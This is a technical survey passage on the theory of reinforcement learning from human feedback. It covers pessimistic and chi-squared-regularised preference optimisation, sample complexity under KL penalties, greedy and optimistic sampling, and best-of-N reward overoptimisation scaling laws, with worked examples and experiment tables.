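When the reward model is a neural network, developers usually cannot compute the lowest reward over a confidence set. Zhu and colleagues suggest regularising towards the original policy as a practical substitute. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the usual KL penalty is a poor substitute because it grows much more slowly than the uncertainty it should represent.

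To see why, let ε be the root-mean-square error in reward differences between pairs drawn from the reference. The chi-squared factor in Tang and colleagues' bound applies here too, so the average error when one response comes from π instead is at most

ε·√C(π).

Suppose ε = 0.01 and π always gives the same response, which has reference probability one in a million. The possible error is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, while the KL divergence is 13.8. Offsetting this error with a KL penalty would require β = 0.72, and a weight that high could prevent useful changes elsewhere.

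Huang and colleagues penalise the chi-squared divergence instead. Let π̂ maximise E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·C(π), where β is now the weight on this penalty. Comparing π̂ with π_c gives

V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ ε√C(π_c) + (β/2)·C(π_c) + [ε√C(π̂) − (β/2)·C(π̂)].

The bracket is at most ε²/(2β) for any policy the algorithm returns, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the possible error. Choosing β = ε/√C(π_c) makes the whole bound 2ε√C(π_c). The penalty therefore gives a single-policy guarantee without an explicit confidence set.

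Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes one line of direct preference optimisation. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in the loss with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref),

and clips the resulting reward differences. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty that Huang and colleagues keep alongside the chi-squared one. With the chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses zero probability, and the algorithm can no longer recover their rewards from the policy. Any positive weight on the KL part gives the same form of guarantee.

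The resulting policy is not an exponential tilt. For rewards between 0 and 1, its largest density ratio grows roughly like 1 + 1/β as β falls, whereas an exponentially tilted policy's can grow like exp(1/β). At β = 0.05, these expressions equal 21 and about 500 million.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which a safe response has reference probability 1/2 and reward 1/2. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The remaining probability goes to a response with reward 0. The reward class contains only two functions, which disagree about which rare response has reward 1. For large n, there is a 13.5% chance that n comparisons include neither rare response, and fitting may then yield the wrong function.

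With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, exponential tilting with the wrong function produces the bad response 96% of the time and loses 0.48 compared with the safe response. The chi-squared version produces it only 0.5% of the time and loses 0.003.

With a better choice of temperature, the tilted policy performs well in this example. At β = 1/log n, or 0.145, its loss is only 0.03 and shrinks like 1/√n. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that no temperature works in general. Their claim concerns expected reward without the penalty, and some results for the regularised gap do not need pessimism.

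Their guarantee has the form derived above, with an ε² that shrinks like 1/n, provided the policy class contains the optimal policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty. The best β depends on C(π_c), which the developer does not know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n does not require knowing C(π_c), but the loss then grows with C(π_c) instead of its square root.

They also tested the method on a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model. The table shows win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

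| β | Passes over the data | Chi-squared method | Direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results of the two methods are statistically indistinguishable. The chi-squared method degrades much less when β is low or training is long, though the same β also gives a stronger penalty in that method. The experiment is therefore better evidence for robustness to poor tuning than for better peak performance.

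The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can be cyclic, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, there may be no reward function to maximise. For this case, Huang and colleagues look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. They prove that covering such a policy is not enough, because the learner also needs information about the opponents. Their counterexample has only two candidate preference models, yet no algorithm can get its worst-case error below 1/8, however much data it has.

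### Training against an adversarial reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, introduce pessimism through an imagined adversary. For each policy, the adversary chooses a reward function that gives the policy a low score relative to a baseline policy, but pays for any failure to fit the comparisons. The developer then chooses the policy with the best outcome:

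max over π of min over r of { η·(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + loss(r) }.

Lowering a reward increases the loss more where there are many comparisons, so the adversary can lower rewards further where there are few. The parameter η sets how much weight the policy's score gets relative to the fit.

Solving this problem directly is difficult, so Liu and colleagues exchange the maximum and the minimum. The policy's best reply to a fixed reward is the tilted policy, and substituting it leaves an ordinary loss for direct preference optimisation plus an imitation term,

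−ηβ·E_base[log π(x)].

They usually take the preferred responses in the data as the baseline. Suppose there are three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the data contain a single comparison, in which *a* beats *b*. Direct preference optimisation can minimise its loss by giving *b* zero probability and splitting the rest equally between *a* and the unseen response *c*, even if *c* is the worst of the three. The imitation term favours putting more probability on *a*, so minimising the combined loss puts all of the probability there.

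Liu and colleagues prove that the maximin policy's loss relative to a comparator shrinks like 1/√n. The bound grows with the square of a coverage coefficient and with the comparator's KL divergence from the reference. The coefficient is the worst-case ratio, over the reward class, of the average error in reward differences under the comparator to the root-mean-square error on the data. It never exceeds the largest density ratio and can be much smaller.

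Exchanging the maximum and minimum requires a convexity condition, which a class of linear rewards satisfies. Huang and colleagues object that language models do not satisfy it, and prove that the combined loss can fail without it. In their example with two rare responses, the policy must account for both reward functions in the original order. After the exchange, the adversary commits to one function and the policy tilts towards the response that function rewards most. When the baseline is the reference, the imitation term cannot break the tie between the two tilted policies, because both imitate the baseline equally well. If the class also contained the average of the two functions, the adversary could choose it, and neither rare response would then have a higher reward than the safe one.

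### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The proof for the pessimistic estimator fails if the confidence set does not contain the true reward. If the lower bound is too high for some response, the policy can overproduce that response, just as it can when an ordinary fitted reward is too high. The main objection to pessimism is that nobody has a reliable confidence set for a large neural reward model. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) cautions that the maximum-likelihood bound does not automatically extend to jointly trained or overparameterised networks.

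Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term that remains even with unlimited data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove that term in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They replace the feature differences in Σ with differences between the two rewards' gradients with respect to the model's parameters. If the smallest eigenvalue α of the new matrix is positive, and some smoothness and size conditions hold, the parameter error shrinks like 1/√n.

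Chen and colleagues also prove a version that evaluates the gradients at the fitted parameters, so a developer can compute the matrix without knowing the true parameters. For a linear reward without regularisation, the resulting bound on the policy's loss is proportional to 1/(α√n), so if α halves, a developer needs four times as many comparisons to keep the same bound.

This bound needs no pessimism because a positive α means that the comparisons inform every direction in parameter space, which is a demanding form of coverage. With n comparisons, the matrix has rank at most n, so a model with more parameters than comparisons has α = 0 and the bound gives no guarantee. Chen and colleagues also assume that the model can represent the true reward exactly. If it cannot, the confidence set must allow for an error that may not vanish with more data.

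Ensembles offer an approximate measure of uncertainty for larger models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies and converts each into an implicit reward. Each reward is determined only up to a constant for each prompt, so the method uses the data to centre the rewards before scoring each response by the lowest of them. It then uses rejection sampling to draw from the resulting policy. The minimum is pessimistic where the ensemble members disagree, but it cannot reveal an error they all share.

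Huang and colleagues use the density ratio, which the developer can calculate from the two policies, instead of estimating the uncertainty of each reward. Their proof still assumes that the fitted reward is accurate on average under the reference. The ratio is also coarse because it penalises two equally rare responses equally, even if the reward of one can be inferred from the comparisons through shared features, as it was for a₄. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some other methods achieve tighter coverage measures that account for such structure.

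### Good responses that pessimism gives up

A policy optimised against a valid lower bound can still miss the best response. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pessimistic policies avoid poorly covered regions even when the true value there might be high.

Chen and colleagues give an example with four responses whose rewards depend on three weights. Half of the comparisons inform the first weight and half inform the second, so none informs the third, which affects only the fourth response. That response has a true reward of 1, and none of the others exceeds 0, but the pessimistic policy gives it zero probability however many comparisons the developer collects.

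The usual reply is that the data do not support any other choice. If the third weight were −1 instead of 1, the comparisons would look the same but the fourth response would be the worst. An algorithm that chose the fourth response when the weight was 1 would also choose it when the weight was −1. The single-policy guarantee is only to match policies that the data cover, not the best response. Huang and colleagues regard this guarantee as essentially the best that a fixed dataset allows.

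A developer who can collect more comparisons can do better by asking about the uncertain responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair whose feature difference v has the largest ‖v‖_Σ⁻¹. In the example, that pair would contain the fourth response.

Chen and colleagues use a related rule, choosing comparisons that raise the smallest eigenvalue of their gradient matrix. They tested it on a simulated running robot with an 84-parameter reward model. After 100 initial comparisons, the model predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 random samples raised accuracy to 77%, while adding 50 chosen by the rule instead raised it to 96%. The test was small, and they say that finding the smallest eigenvalue efficiently for large models remains an open problem.

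## The case that the KL penalty makes small reward errors cheap

Some theorists argue that at a fixed temperature, the KL penalty limits the harm from small reward errors even without a pessimistic correction to the fitted reward before tilting. Their argument concerns the regularised gap, which counts the penalty as well as the reward. For small errors, this gap grows with the square of the reward error, so about 1/ε samples are enough to bring it down to ε, whereas the usual analysis requires 1/ε².

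### Why the gap is quadratic

Let Δ(x) = r̂(x) − r*(x) be the error in the learned reward, and suppose the developer deploys at the target temperature β. Use the path from the bridge lemma again, this time without truncation, so that π_t is the tilt of the reference by r* + tΔ. Relative to the target policy,

π_t(x) = π_target(x)·exp(tΔ(x)/β)/Z_t,

where Z_t is the normalising constant. The divergence from the target is therefore

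KL(π_t‖target) = t·E_t[Δ]/β − log Z_t.

The derivative of log Z_t is E_t[Δ]/β. This cancels one of the terms from the product rule, and what remains is t/β times the derivative of E_t[Δ], which is Var_t(Δ)/β. The regularised gap is β times the divergence at t = 1, so

regularised gap = (1/β)·∫ t·Var_t(Δ) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1.

This is exact. If the variance hardly changes along the path, the integral of t contributes a factor of 1/2 and

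regularised gap ≈ Var(Δ)/(2β).

The gap has no term proportional to the error itself because the target policy maximises the objective, and a small step away from a smooth maximum barely lowers the objective.

The example with the overrated response C shows how accurate the approximation is. The true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, and β = 1. In the table, the reward model overrates C by different amounts, and the variance is taken under the target policy.

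| Error in C's reward | Regularised gap | Var(Δ)/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2208 | 0.0675 |
| 1 | 0.0313 | 0.0169 |
| 0.5 | 0.0058 | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |

For the largest error, the approximation is too low by a factor of three. This is because the deployed policy produces C six times as often as the target does, which raises the variance along the path. The approximation becomes accurate once the error is well below the temperature.

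A bound that holds for errors of any size follows from the same identity. If the values of Δ span a range of width M, its variance never exceeds M²/4, so the gap is at most M²/(8β). The gap is also at most M. To see this, note that the deployed policy maximises the objective under the learned reward, so the target's only advantage under the true reward comes from the errors:

regularised gap ≤ E_deployed[Δ] − E_target[Δ] ≤ M.

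For errors larger than 8β, this second bound is the smaller one, and the penalty no longer helps.

### From squared error to sample size

Until recently, theorists used only the second kind of bound. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, trace the older 1/ε² results to this choice. If the reward model's average squared error on its data distribution is v/n after n samples, its typical error is √(v/n), and a bound proportional to that error falls below ε only when n reaches about v/ε². The quadratic bound is v/(2βn), which falls below ε when n reaches about v/(2βε).

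The difficulty is that the variance in the identity is an average over the policies on the path, whereas v/n is an average over the data. Zhao and colleagues connect the two with a coverage assumption on the reward functions. Let D² be the smallest number such that, for any two candidate reward functions and any response,

(their difference at that response)² ≤ D²·(their average squared difference under the reference).

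For rewards that are linear in d features, D² is of order d if the reference is well chosen. D² can be much larger for a more flexible class of rewards. For example, if two candidate rewards differ only at a response with reference probability one in a million, D² is at least a million.

Their algorithm collects data in two stages. It first draws responses from the reference, fits a reward and forms its tilted policy. It then draws further responses from that tilted policy and refits the reward to all the data. The first stage has to make the error at most β at every response, which takes about D²/β² samples. Every policy on the path then has a density ratio of at most e⁴ to the one that produced the second batch, so an average over that batch can stand in for the average over the path. The second stage needs about 1/(βε) samples. Ignoring constants and the size of the reward class, the total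 is

D²/β² + 1/(βε).

Coverage adds to the number of samples here, whereas in the older bounds it multiplied 1/ε². The first stage can still need more samples than the second. With β = 0.1 and D² = 100, the first stage takes 10,000 samples, and the second takes 1,000 for a gap of 0.01. The second stage, which scales as 1/ε, needs more samples than the first only when ε is below β/D², or 0.001 in this example.

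Zhao and colleagues prove this result first for noisy scores and then for Bradley–Terry comparisons. With comparisons, adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't affect the coverage condition. Both sample sizes also gain a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward, because comparisons between responses with very different rewards have nearly certain outcomes and so carry little information.

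They also prove a lower bound that has the same form for scores and comparisons. For ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4, every algorithm faces some problem on which it needs at least on the order of

log N·min{1/(βε), 1/ε²}

samples, where N is the number of functions needed to approximate every candidate reward to within ε. The minimum switches from one expression to the other at ε = β. A developer who wants a gap much smaller than the temperature can benefit from the penalty, and one who will accept a gap larger than the temperature cannot.

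### Optimism and pessimism move the error

The two-stage algorithm controls the whole path by making the reward accurate everywhere. A developer can avoid that if the errors all have the same sign. The derivative of E_t[Δ²] along the path is Cov_t(Δ², Δ)/β. If the learned reward is never too low, Δ² increases with Δ and the covariance cannot be negative. The average squared error is then largest at the end of the path, under the deployed policy:

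regularised gap ≤ E_deployed[Δ²]/(2β).

If the learned reward is never too high, the covariance has the opposite sign and the average is largest at the start, under the target:

regularised gap ≤ E_target[Δ²]/(2β).

Optimism, which scores responses by an upper confidence bound, therefore suits a developer who can label the deployed policy's responses, while pessimism suits one with a fixed dataset that covers the target.

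Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, study the pessimistic case in the simplest setting, with S prompts, A possible responses to each and no assumed relation between their rewards. The data are noisy scores for responses that the reference produced. The algorithm, KL-PCB, averages the scores of each response, subtracts a margin proportional to 1/√(number of scores), and tilts the reference by the result. A response that the reference gives with probability π_ref(x) has about n·π_ref(x) scores when there is one prompt, so its squared error is about 1/(n·π_ref(x)). Averaging this under the target gives

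Σ_x π_target(x)/(n·π_ref(x)) ≤ A·C*/n,

where C* is the target's largest density ratio. Spreading the data over S prompts multiplies the result by S. Up to logarithms, Ji and colleagues prove a gap of

S·A·C*/(βn)

when n is above about S·A·C*/β², and √(S·A·C*/n) when n is below it. At the crossover, both expressions equal β.

They also prove that no algorithm can do better on the hardest problems, apart from logarithmic factors, once 1/β and n are large enough relative to the other quantities. When the penalty is strong, the target's probabilities depend on every reward, so a mistake about any response makes the learned policy worse. When it is weak, the hardest problems they construct have many responses tied for best. If only one of A equally likely responses were best, C* would approach A, and the bound would have no separate factor of A. If a third of the responses tie for best, the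 target spreads over that third and C* is only about 3, but each response still has just n/A scores.

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh use optimism to learn over T rounds from noisy scores of the policy's own responses. Their algorithm, upper confidence sampling, keeps a confidence interval for each response's reward and tilts by the upper end. The error in a response's score is then at most the width w of its interval. The total regularised gap over all rounds is at most the sum of the expected widths, and also at most

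(1/(2β))·Σ E[w_t²],

plus a small allowance in each case for intervals that miss the truth.

Suppose the width in round t is 1/√t. Over 10,000 rounds the widths sum to 199, but their squares sum to only 9.8, because the sum of 1/t grows like log T. The bound based on squared widths is 49 at β = 0.1, about a quarter of the bound based on the widths themselves, but it rises to 245 at β = 0.02, where the bound based on the widths is better. For linear rewards with d features, the general bound is the smaller of d√T and d²/β, up to logarithms. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh have no matching lower bound for the joint dependence on the horizon, the temperature and the size of the reward class.

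The second algorithm replaces the upper bound with a reward function drawn at random from the Bayesian posterior. This draw can overestimate some rewards and underestimate others, but given the data, it has the same distribution as the true reward function, so neither is higher on average. This symmetry gives a squared-width bound with twice the constant, averaged over the prior.

### Tilting by the plain estimate

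Most developers tilt by the fitted reward without either correction. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this greedy sampling and proves that it achieves the fast rates from comparisons alone. Despite the name, the policy still samples at random, unlike the greedy policy in Zhu and colleagues' four-response example.

The proof relies on the fact that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, tilting can change a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β) in either direction. Data from the reference policy therefore cover every policy that the algorithm could return, including those on the path between the target and the deployed policy. Without the KL penalty, the best policy can put all its probability on one response, so the change in probability has no such limit.

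With a fixed dataset of Bradley–Terry comparisons, Wu and colleagues show that the regularised gap is at most ε with high probability when the number of comparisons is at least

(6/β)·exp(2/β + 1)·C·log(N/δ)/ε.

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and C is the largest ratio of a response pair's probability under the reference to its frequency in the data. If the pairs match the reference, C is 1, and at β = 1 the numerical factor is about 120. In the four-response example the data never include a₄, so if the reference can produce a₄, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

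In each round of the online version, the algorithm collects a comparison between a response from the current policy and one from the reference, then refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Over T rounds, the total regularised gap grows only like log T, multiplied by exp(1/β) and by a measure of how often a new comparison can differ from the prediction based on earlier ones.

Wu and colleagues prove results of the same order when people's preferences do not follow any reward function. Their algorithm estimates the probability that one response beats another and looks for a policy that does at least as well as every opponent, with a KL penalty on both players. Earlier work on this problem had regret of order √T and needed 1/ε² comparisons offline.

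The exponential factor comes from leaving the estimate uncorrected. An uncorrected estimate can underrate a good response, so the policy seldom produces it. At a low temperature, gathering the evidence that would correct the mistake may then take many rounds. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh find the same kind of factor for any method whose scores merely stay inside the confidence intervals, and show that optimism removes it. Ji and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm avoids it offline.

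Wu and colleagues' simulations do not test this weakness. They used six responses, five-dimensional features and a temperature of β = 1, where exp(1/β) is only 2.7. Greedy and optimistic sampling learned at nearly the same rate, but greedy accumulated slightly more regret.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves the fast rates for any strongly convex penalty, not just the KL divergence. A strongly convex penalty curves upwards at least as sharply as some fixed quadratic. The feedback again consists of comparisons, with preference probabilities that depend on pairs of features and need not come from a reward. If the features are diverse enough, the total regularised loss of greedy sampling grows like a power of log T. Small errors therefore cause little loss because of the penalty's curvature.

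### When only the top response matters

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) argues that even logarithmic regret makes greedy sampling look slower than it is in practice, because the regularised gap reaches zero only when every probability in the policy is right. Kang instead measures the true reward lost by always giving the response that the learned reward ranks highest, and calls this temperature-zero regret. The method still uses ordinary tilting to collect comparisons and fit the reward.

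The theorems assume that under the true reward function, and under every candidate, the best response to each prompt beats every other by at least a fixed margin. They also assume that the candidates form a compact set containing the true reward function. Under these conditions, a candidate either picks the right response for almost every prompt or loses at least some fixed amount. Any candidate that loses that much also has an average log-loss on comparisons that is higher than the true reward function's by at least some γ, so the probability that it fits n comparisons best falls exponentially in n. When the compared responses come from the reference policy, reaching a regret of ε therefore takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε). In online learning, the total regret stays below a constant however long learning continues.

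The exponential bound can need millions of comparisons before it falls noticeably. Its rate for pairwise comparisons is γ²/(128·(log 2 + 2B)²), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring. If B = 1 and γ = 0.01, the rate is about one in nine million. The margin assumption is also hard to accept for open-ended writing, where a response usually has paraphrases of almost equal quality. Kang argues that people could not reliably tell such responses apart, but the theorem still excludes them.

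Kang's experiments reuse Wu and colleagues' setting with six responses. In the online version, with temperatures of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the loss from the top-ranked response was close to zero well before round 100. In the offline version, an exponential curve fitted the decline up to 1,000 comparisons better than a curve proportional to 1/n (R² of 0.875 against 0.656 on a logarithmic scale). Kang searched for a problem with a margin of at least 0.2 and accepted the 47th candidate, whose smallest margin was 0.27. The fitted class also included a reward that ties all six responses, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The experiments suggest that the fast decline can occur even when the theorem's conditions are not fully met, in a problem chosen to have a clear winner.

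### Learning transitions instead of rewards

The sharpest result on the two regimes, from *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026), concerns an agent that moves between states by choosing actions over many steps. The agent knows the reward for each action in each state, which lies between 0 and 1, but not the probabilities of the next state. It learns these probabilities from a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the agent asks about. The feedback therefore consists of transitions, with no scores or comparisons.

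Let K be the number of state–action pairs and H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, where γ is now the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. The objective is the discounted sum of rewards minus β times the KL divergence at each step. Liu's algorithm draws the same number of next states for every pair, estimates the transition probabilities by their frequencies, and computes the best policy for the estimated environment. Up to logarithms, the number of draws it needs for a regularised gap of ε from every starting state is

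K·H³/(ε·max{ε, β}) + K·H.

The maximum is ε when the tolerance ε is larger than the temperature β, which gives the usual 1/ε² rate. Otherwise it is β, and the rate is 1/ε for fixed β. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the denominator is 0.001, compared with 0.0001 without the penalty. With H = 10, the learner therefore needs about one million draws per pair instead of ten million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The penalty reduces the number of draws by a factor of β/ε, which is 100 at ε = 0.001 but only 1, meaning no reduction, at ε = 0.1.

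Earlier bounds did not show a saving in this example. The best previous guarantee was the smaller of K·H³/ε² and K·H⁵/(βε), and at H = 10 the second is ten times the first. The extra powers of H came from the proof method. Once the errors in estimated future reward are below the temperature, the loss at each state is at most about 3/4 of their variance divided by β. Adding the worst possible variance over H steps gives H⁴. But most of the error at one state comes from the states that follow it, so this sum counts the same error repeatedly. Liu tracks the errors along the policy's own trajectories and obtains H³.

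The matching lower bound applies when ε is below about min{H, H²/β}, and covers algorithms that choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. Some upper limit on ε is necessary because the reference policy has a regularised gap of at most H³/(8β), so a developer who tolerates a gap that large needs no data. For β above about H, the range of ε from H²/β to H³/β remains open.

The hard problems in the proof have one decision between two actions. Each leads to a state that pays a reward of 1 per step until the agent leaves it, and one state lasts slightly longer than the other. Let g be the resulting difference in future reward. If the reference gives the actions equal probability and the learner cannot tell which is better, keeping the equal split loses

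β·log cosh(g/(2β)).

This formula gives about g²/(8β) when g is small compared with β, and about g/2 when g is large. The small-g value matches the bound M²/(8β) from the single-step identity, so that bound cannot be improved in general.

Liu tested the theory on this problem, on small random environments and on a ring of 100 states. The table compares the main predictions with the results. The slopes are exponents, so a slope of −1 means that doubling the number of draws halves the loss.

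| Quantity | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in draws per pair, ε above β | −0.5 | −0.53 |
| Slope in draws per pair, ε below β | −1 | −1.01 |
| Exponent of H, ε below β | 3 | 3.02 |
| Exponent of H when no state repeats | 2 | 2.06 |
| Gain from better allocation, two-action problem | 2.50 | 2.57 |
| Gain from better allocation, random environment with 40 pairs | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| Gain from better allocation, second random environment with 40 pairs | 2.19 | 2.23 |

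For the two-action problem with H = 40, the measured loss was proportional to the smaller of √(H³/N) and H³/(βN), to within a factor of 3.6, as the number of draws per pair N went from 100 to 30 million. For the fourth row, Liu replaced each repeating state with a chain of distinct states and computed the loss from a formula. The exponent of H drops in this version because the agent no longer returns to the same state. When states repeat, an error in one transition probability affects the agent at every return, and the roughly H returns account for one of the three powers of H.

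The last three rows concern how to divide a fixed number of samples among transitions. For large samples, Liu derives the exact expected loss, which is again a variance divided by 2β, with each state weighted by how often the best policy visits it. Drawing more samples from the transitions whose errors matter most under this formula reduced the loss by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 compared with equal allocation. A learner would first have to estimate which transitions those are.

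The formula matched the measured loss to within 2.1% on seven test problems with a million draws per pair. It also shows how far a typical problem can be from the worst case. In one random environment with H = 10 and β = 1, the constant was 0.045, while H³/β is 1,000. Most of the simulated sample sizes were smaller than the theorem requires, so the rates appear well before the proof guarantees them.

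Reading the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior means conditioning on high reward. When transitions are random, this also makes lucky transitions more likely, which no policy can do. Liu proves that learning this exact posterior can take a number of samples exponential in H/β. In a further simulation, estimates of the posterior stayed far from the truth until the draws per pair reached about exp(H/(2β)), or 22,000 at H/β = 20. Estimates of the policy that maximises the regularised objective were accurate to within 0.1 from eight draws.

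Liu's theorem applies to preference learning only by analogy. When a language model writes, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so there are no transition probabilities to learn, and the unknown is the reward, which Liu takes as given. In the last step of both problems, an estimation error enters an exponential tilt, and the resulting loss is its variance divided by 2β. For preference comparisons, the direct evidence of a switch at ε ≈ β is Zhao and colleagues' lower bound, which contains the term min{1/(βε), 1/ε²}. This term equals Liu's 1/(ε·max{ε, β}).

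## The case that preference data limit how far to tilt

The results in the last section give the number of comparisons needed at a given temperature. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, instead ask how far the developer should tilt with a given number of comparisons. They conclude that the KL divergence from the reference should grow only with the logarithm of that number. Their work follows earlier experiments on how true reward changes as a policy moves away from the reference.

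### How true reward rises and falls

Many of these experiments use best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. It requires no training, and a larger N favours high learned reward more strongly, much as a lower temperature does. The table applies it to the earlier example, in which response C has a reference probability of 0.05 and a learned reward of 2 but a true reward of 0.

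| N | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

With a few draws, the policy mostly replaces A with B, which is an improvement. With many draws, C almost always appears and is selected.

If no two responses tie, best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at quantile q of the learned reward by N·q^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the policy's responses gives a divergence from the reference of

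log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 5.9 at N = 1,000. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that this formula is in general only an upper bound. In the example, the divergence never exceeds log 20, or 3.0, however large N is.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

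best-of-N: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy. Under best-of-N, the gold reward at first rises in proportion to the square root of the divergence, peaks at d = a/(2b), and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the two coefficients to different kinds of proxy error. If the proxy equals a normally distributed true reward plus independent normal noise, selecting for high scores selects partly for noise. The true reward then rises more slowly than the score but never falls. The paper attributes the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, a proxy trained on data where longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

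The effect of dataset size was less clear. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the labels barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons helped, but extra passes over the same comparisons did not. The coefficients followed no clean trend as the dataset grew, so the experiments did not show how the best divergence depends on the number of comparisons.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, provide a theory of the same curve for a reward model with a fixed root-mean-square error ε under the reference. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a comparator policy with concentrability coefficient C, the loss from best-of-N is, up to a constant, at most

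C·log(1/ε)/N + ε·√N.

The first term is the risk that no good response is among the draws, and the second is the risk of picking an overrated one. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms equal 0.17 at about N = 277. At N = 10,000, the second term alone is 1, the whole reward range. Huang and colleagues prove that the second kind of loss does occur on some problems, and they propose a pessimistic alternative.

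If ε² shrinks like 1/M as the number of comparisons M grows, this bound implies that the best N grows roughly like M^(1/3), and the best divergence like (log M)/3. However, if the comparator's density ratio never exceeds some limit, Huang and colleagues show that N need only be about that limit times log(1/ε), so the best divergence grows even more slowly.

### Two limits on the gain

Aouad and colleagues derive a logarithmic limit without fixing a reward model. They suppose that the possible responses have independent true rewards, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy picks an admissible response without knowing the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The deployed policy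 can use the comparisons in any way, provided that its average divergence from the reference is at most K. Its expected gain over the reference then satisfies

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K holds however much data the developer has. Consider the joint distribution of the rewards, the comparisons, the prompt and the chosen response. The two policies differ only in how they choose, so their joint distributions have a divergence of at most K. As shown at the start, expected reward minus β times the divergence can never exceed β·log Z. Under the reference, the chosen response's reward is normal, so log Z = σ²/(2β²) when we measure rewards from μ. Hence, for any β > 0,

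gain ≤ β·K + σ²/(2β).

The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M holds however far the policy moves. The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the expected reward of every other response is still μ. The policy therefore cannot do better than one that knows the exact rewards of all the compared responses and picks the best admissible one, or settles for μ if they are all worse. Let G be the gain of this ideal policy on a given prompt. Then

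exp(G/β) ≤ 1 + Σ exp((r*(x) − μ)/β),

where the sum runs over the compared responses that are admissible. On average there are at most 2pM of these, so the right-hand side has an expectation of at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(σ²/(2β²)). Jensen's inequality gives E[G] ≤ β·log E[exp(G/β)], and therefore

gain ≤ β·log(1 + 2pM) + σ²/(2β).

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its minimum is σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). The ideal policy uses the exact rewards, so the limit holds for any method of fitting a reward and any amount of label noise.

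### A design that comes close

To show that the bound has the right form, Aouad and colleagues choose m = ⌊√(2M)⌋ responses and compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons. Exact labels would then determine the full ranking. The reference policy samples uniformly from the roughly pm admissible responses in this set. The deployed policy draws a random subset of s ≤ e^K of them and returns the highest-ranked one.

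This policy stays within the budget. Picking one particular member of a subset instead of a random member has a divergence of log s, and averaging over the random subsets cannot increase it. The largest of s independent normal rewards exceeds the mean by about σ√(2·log s) when s is large. The gain is therefore about

σ·√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

With noisy labels, the policy ranks each response by the share of its m − 1 comparisons that it wins. Ranking errors reduce the reward less as m grows, so the same formula holds for large m.

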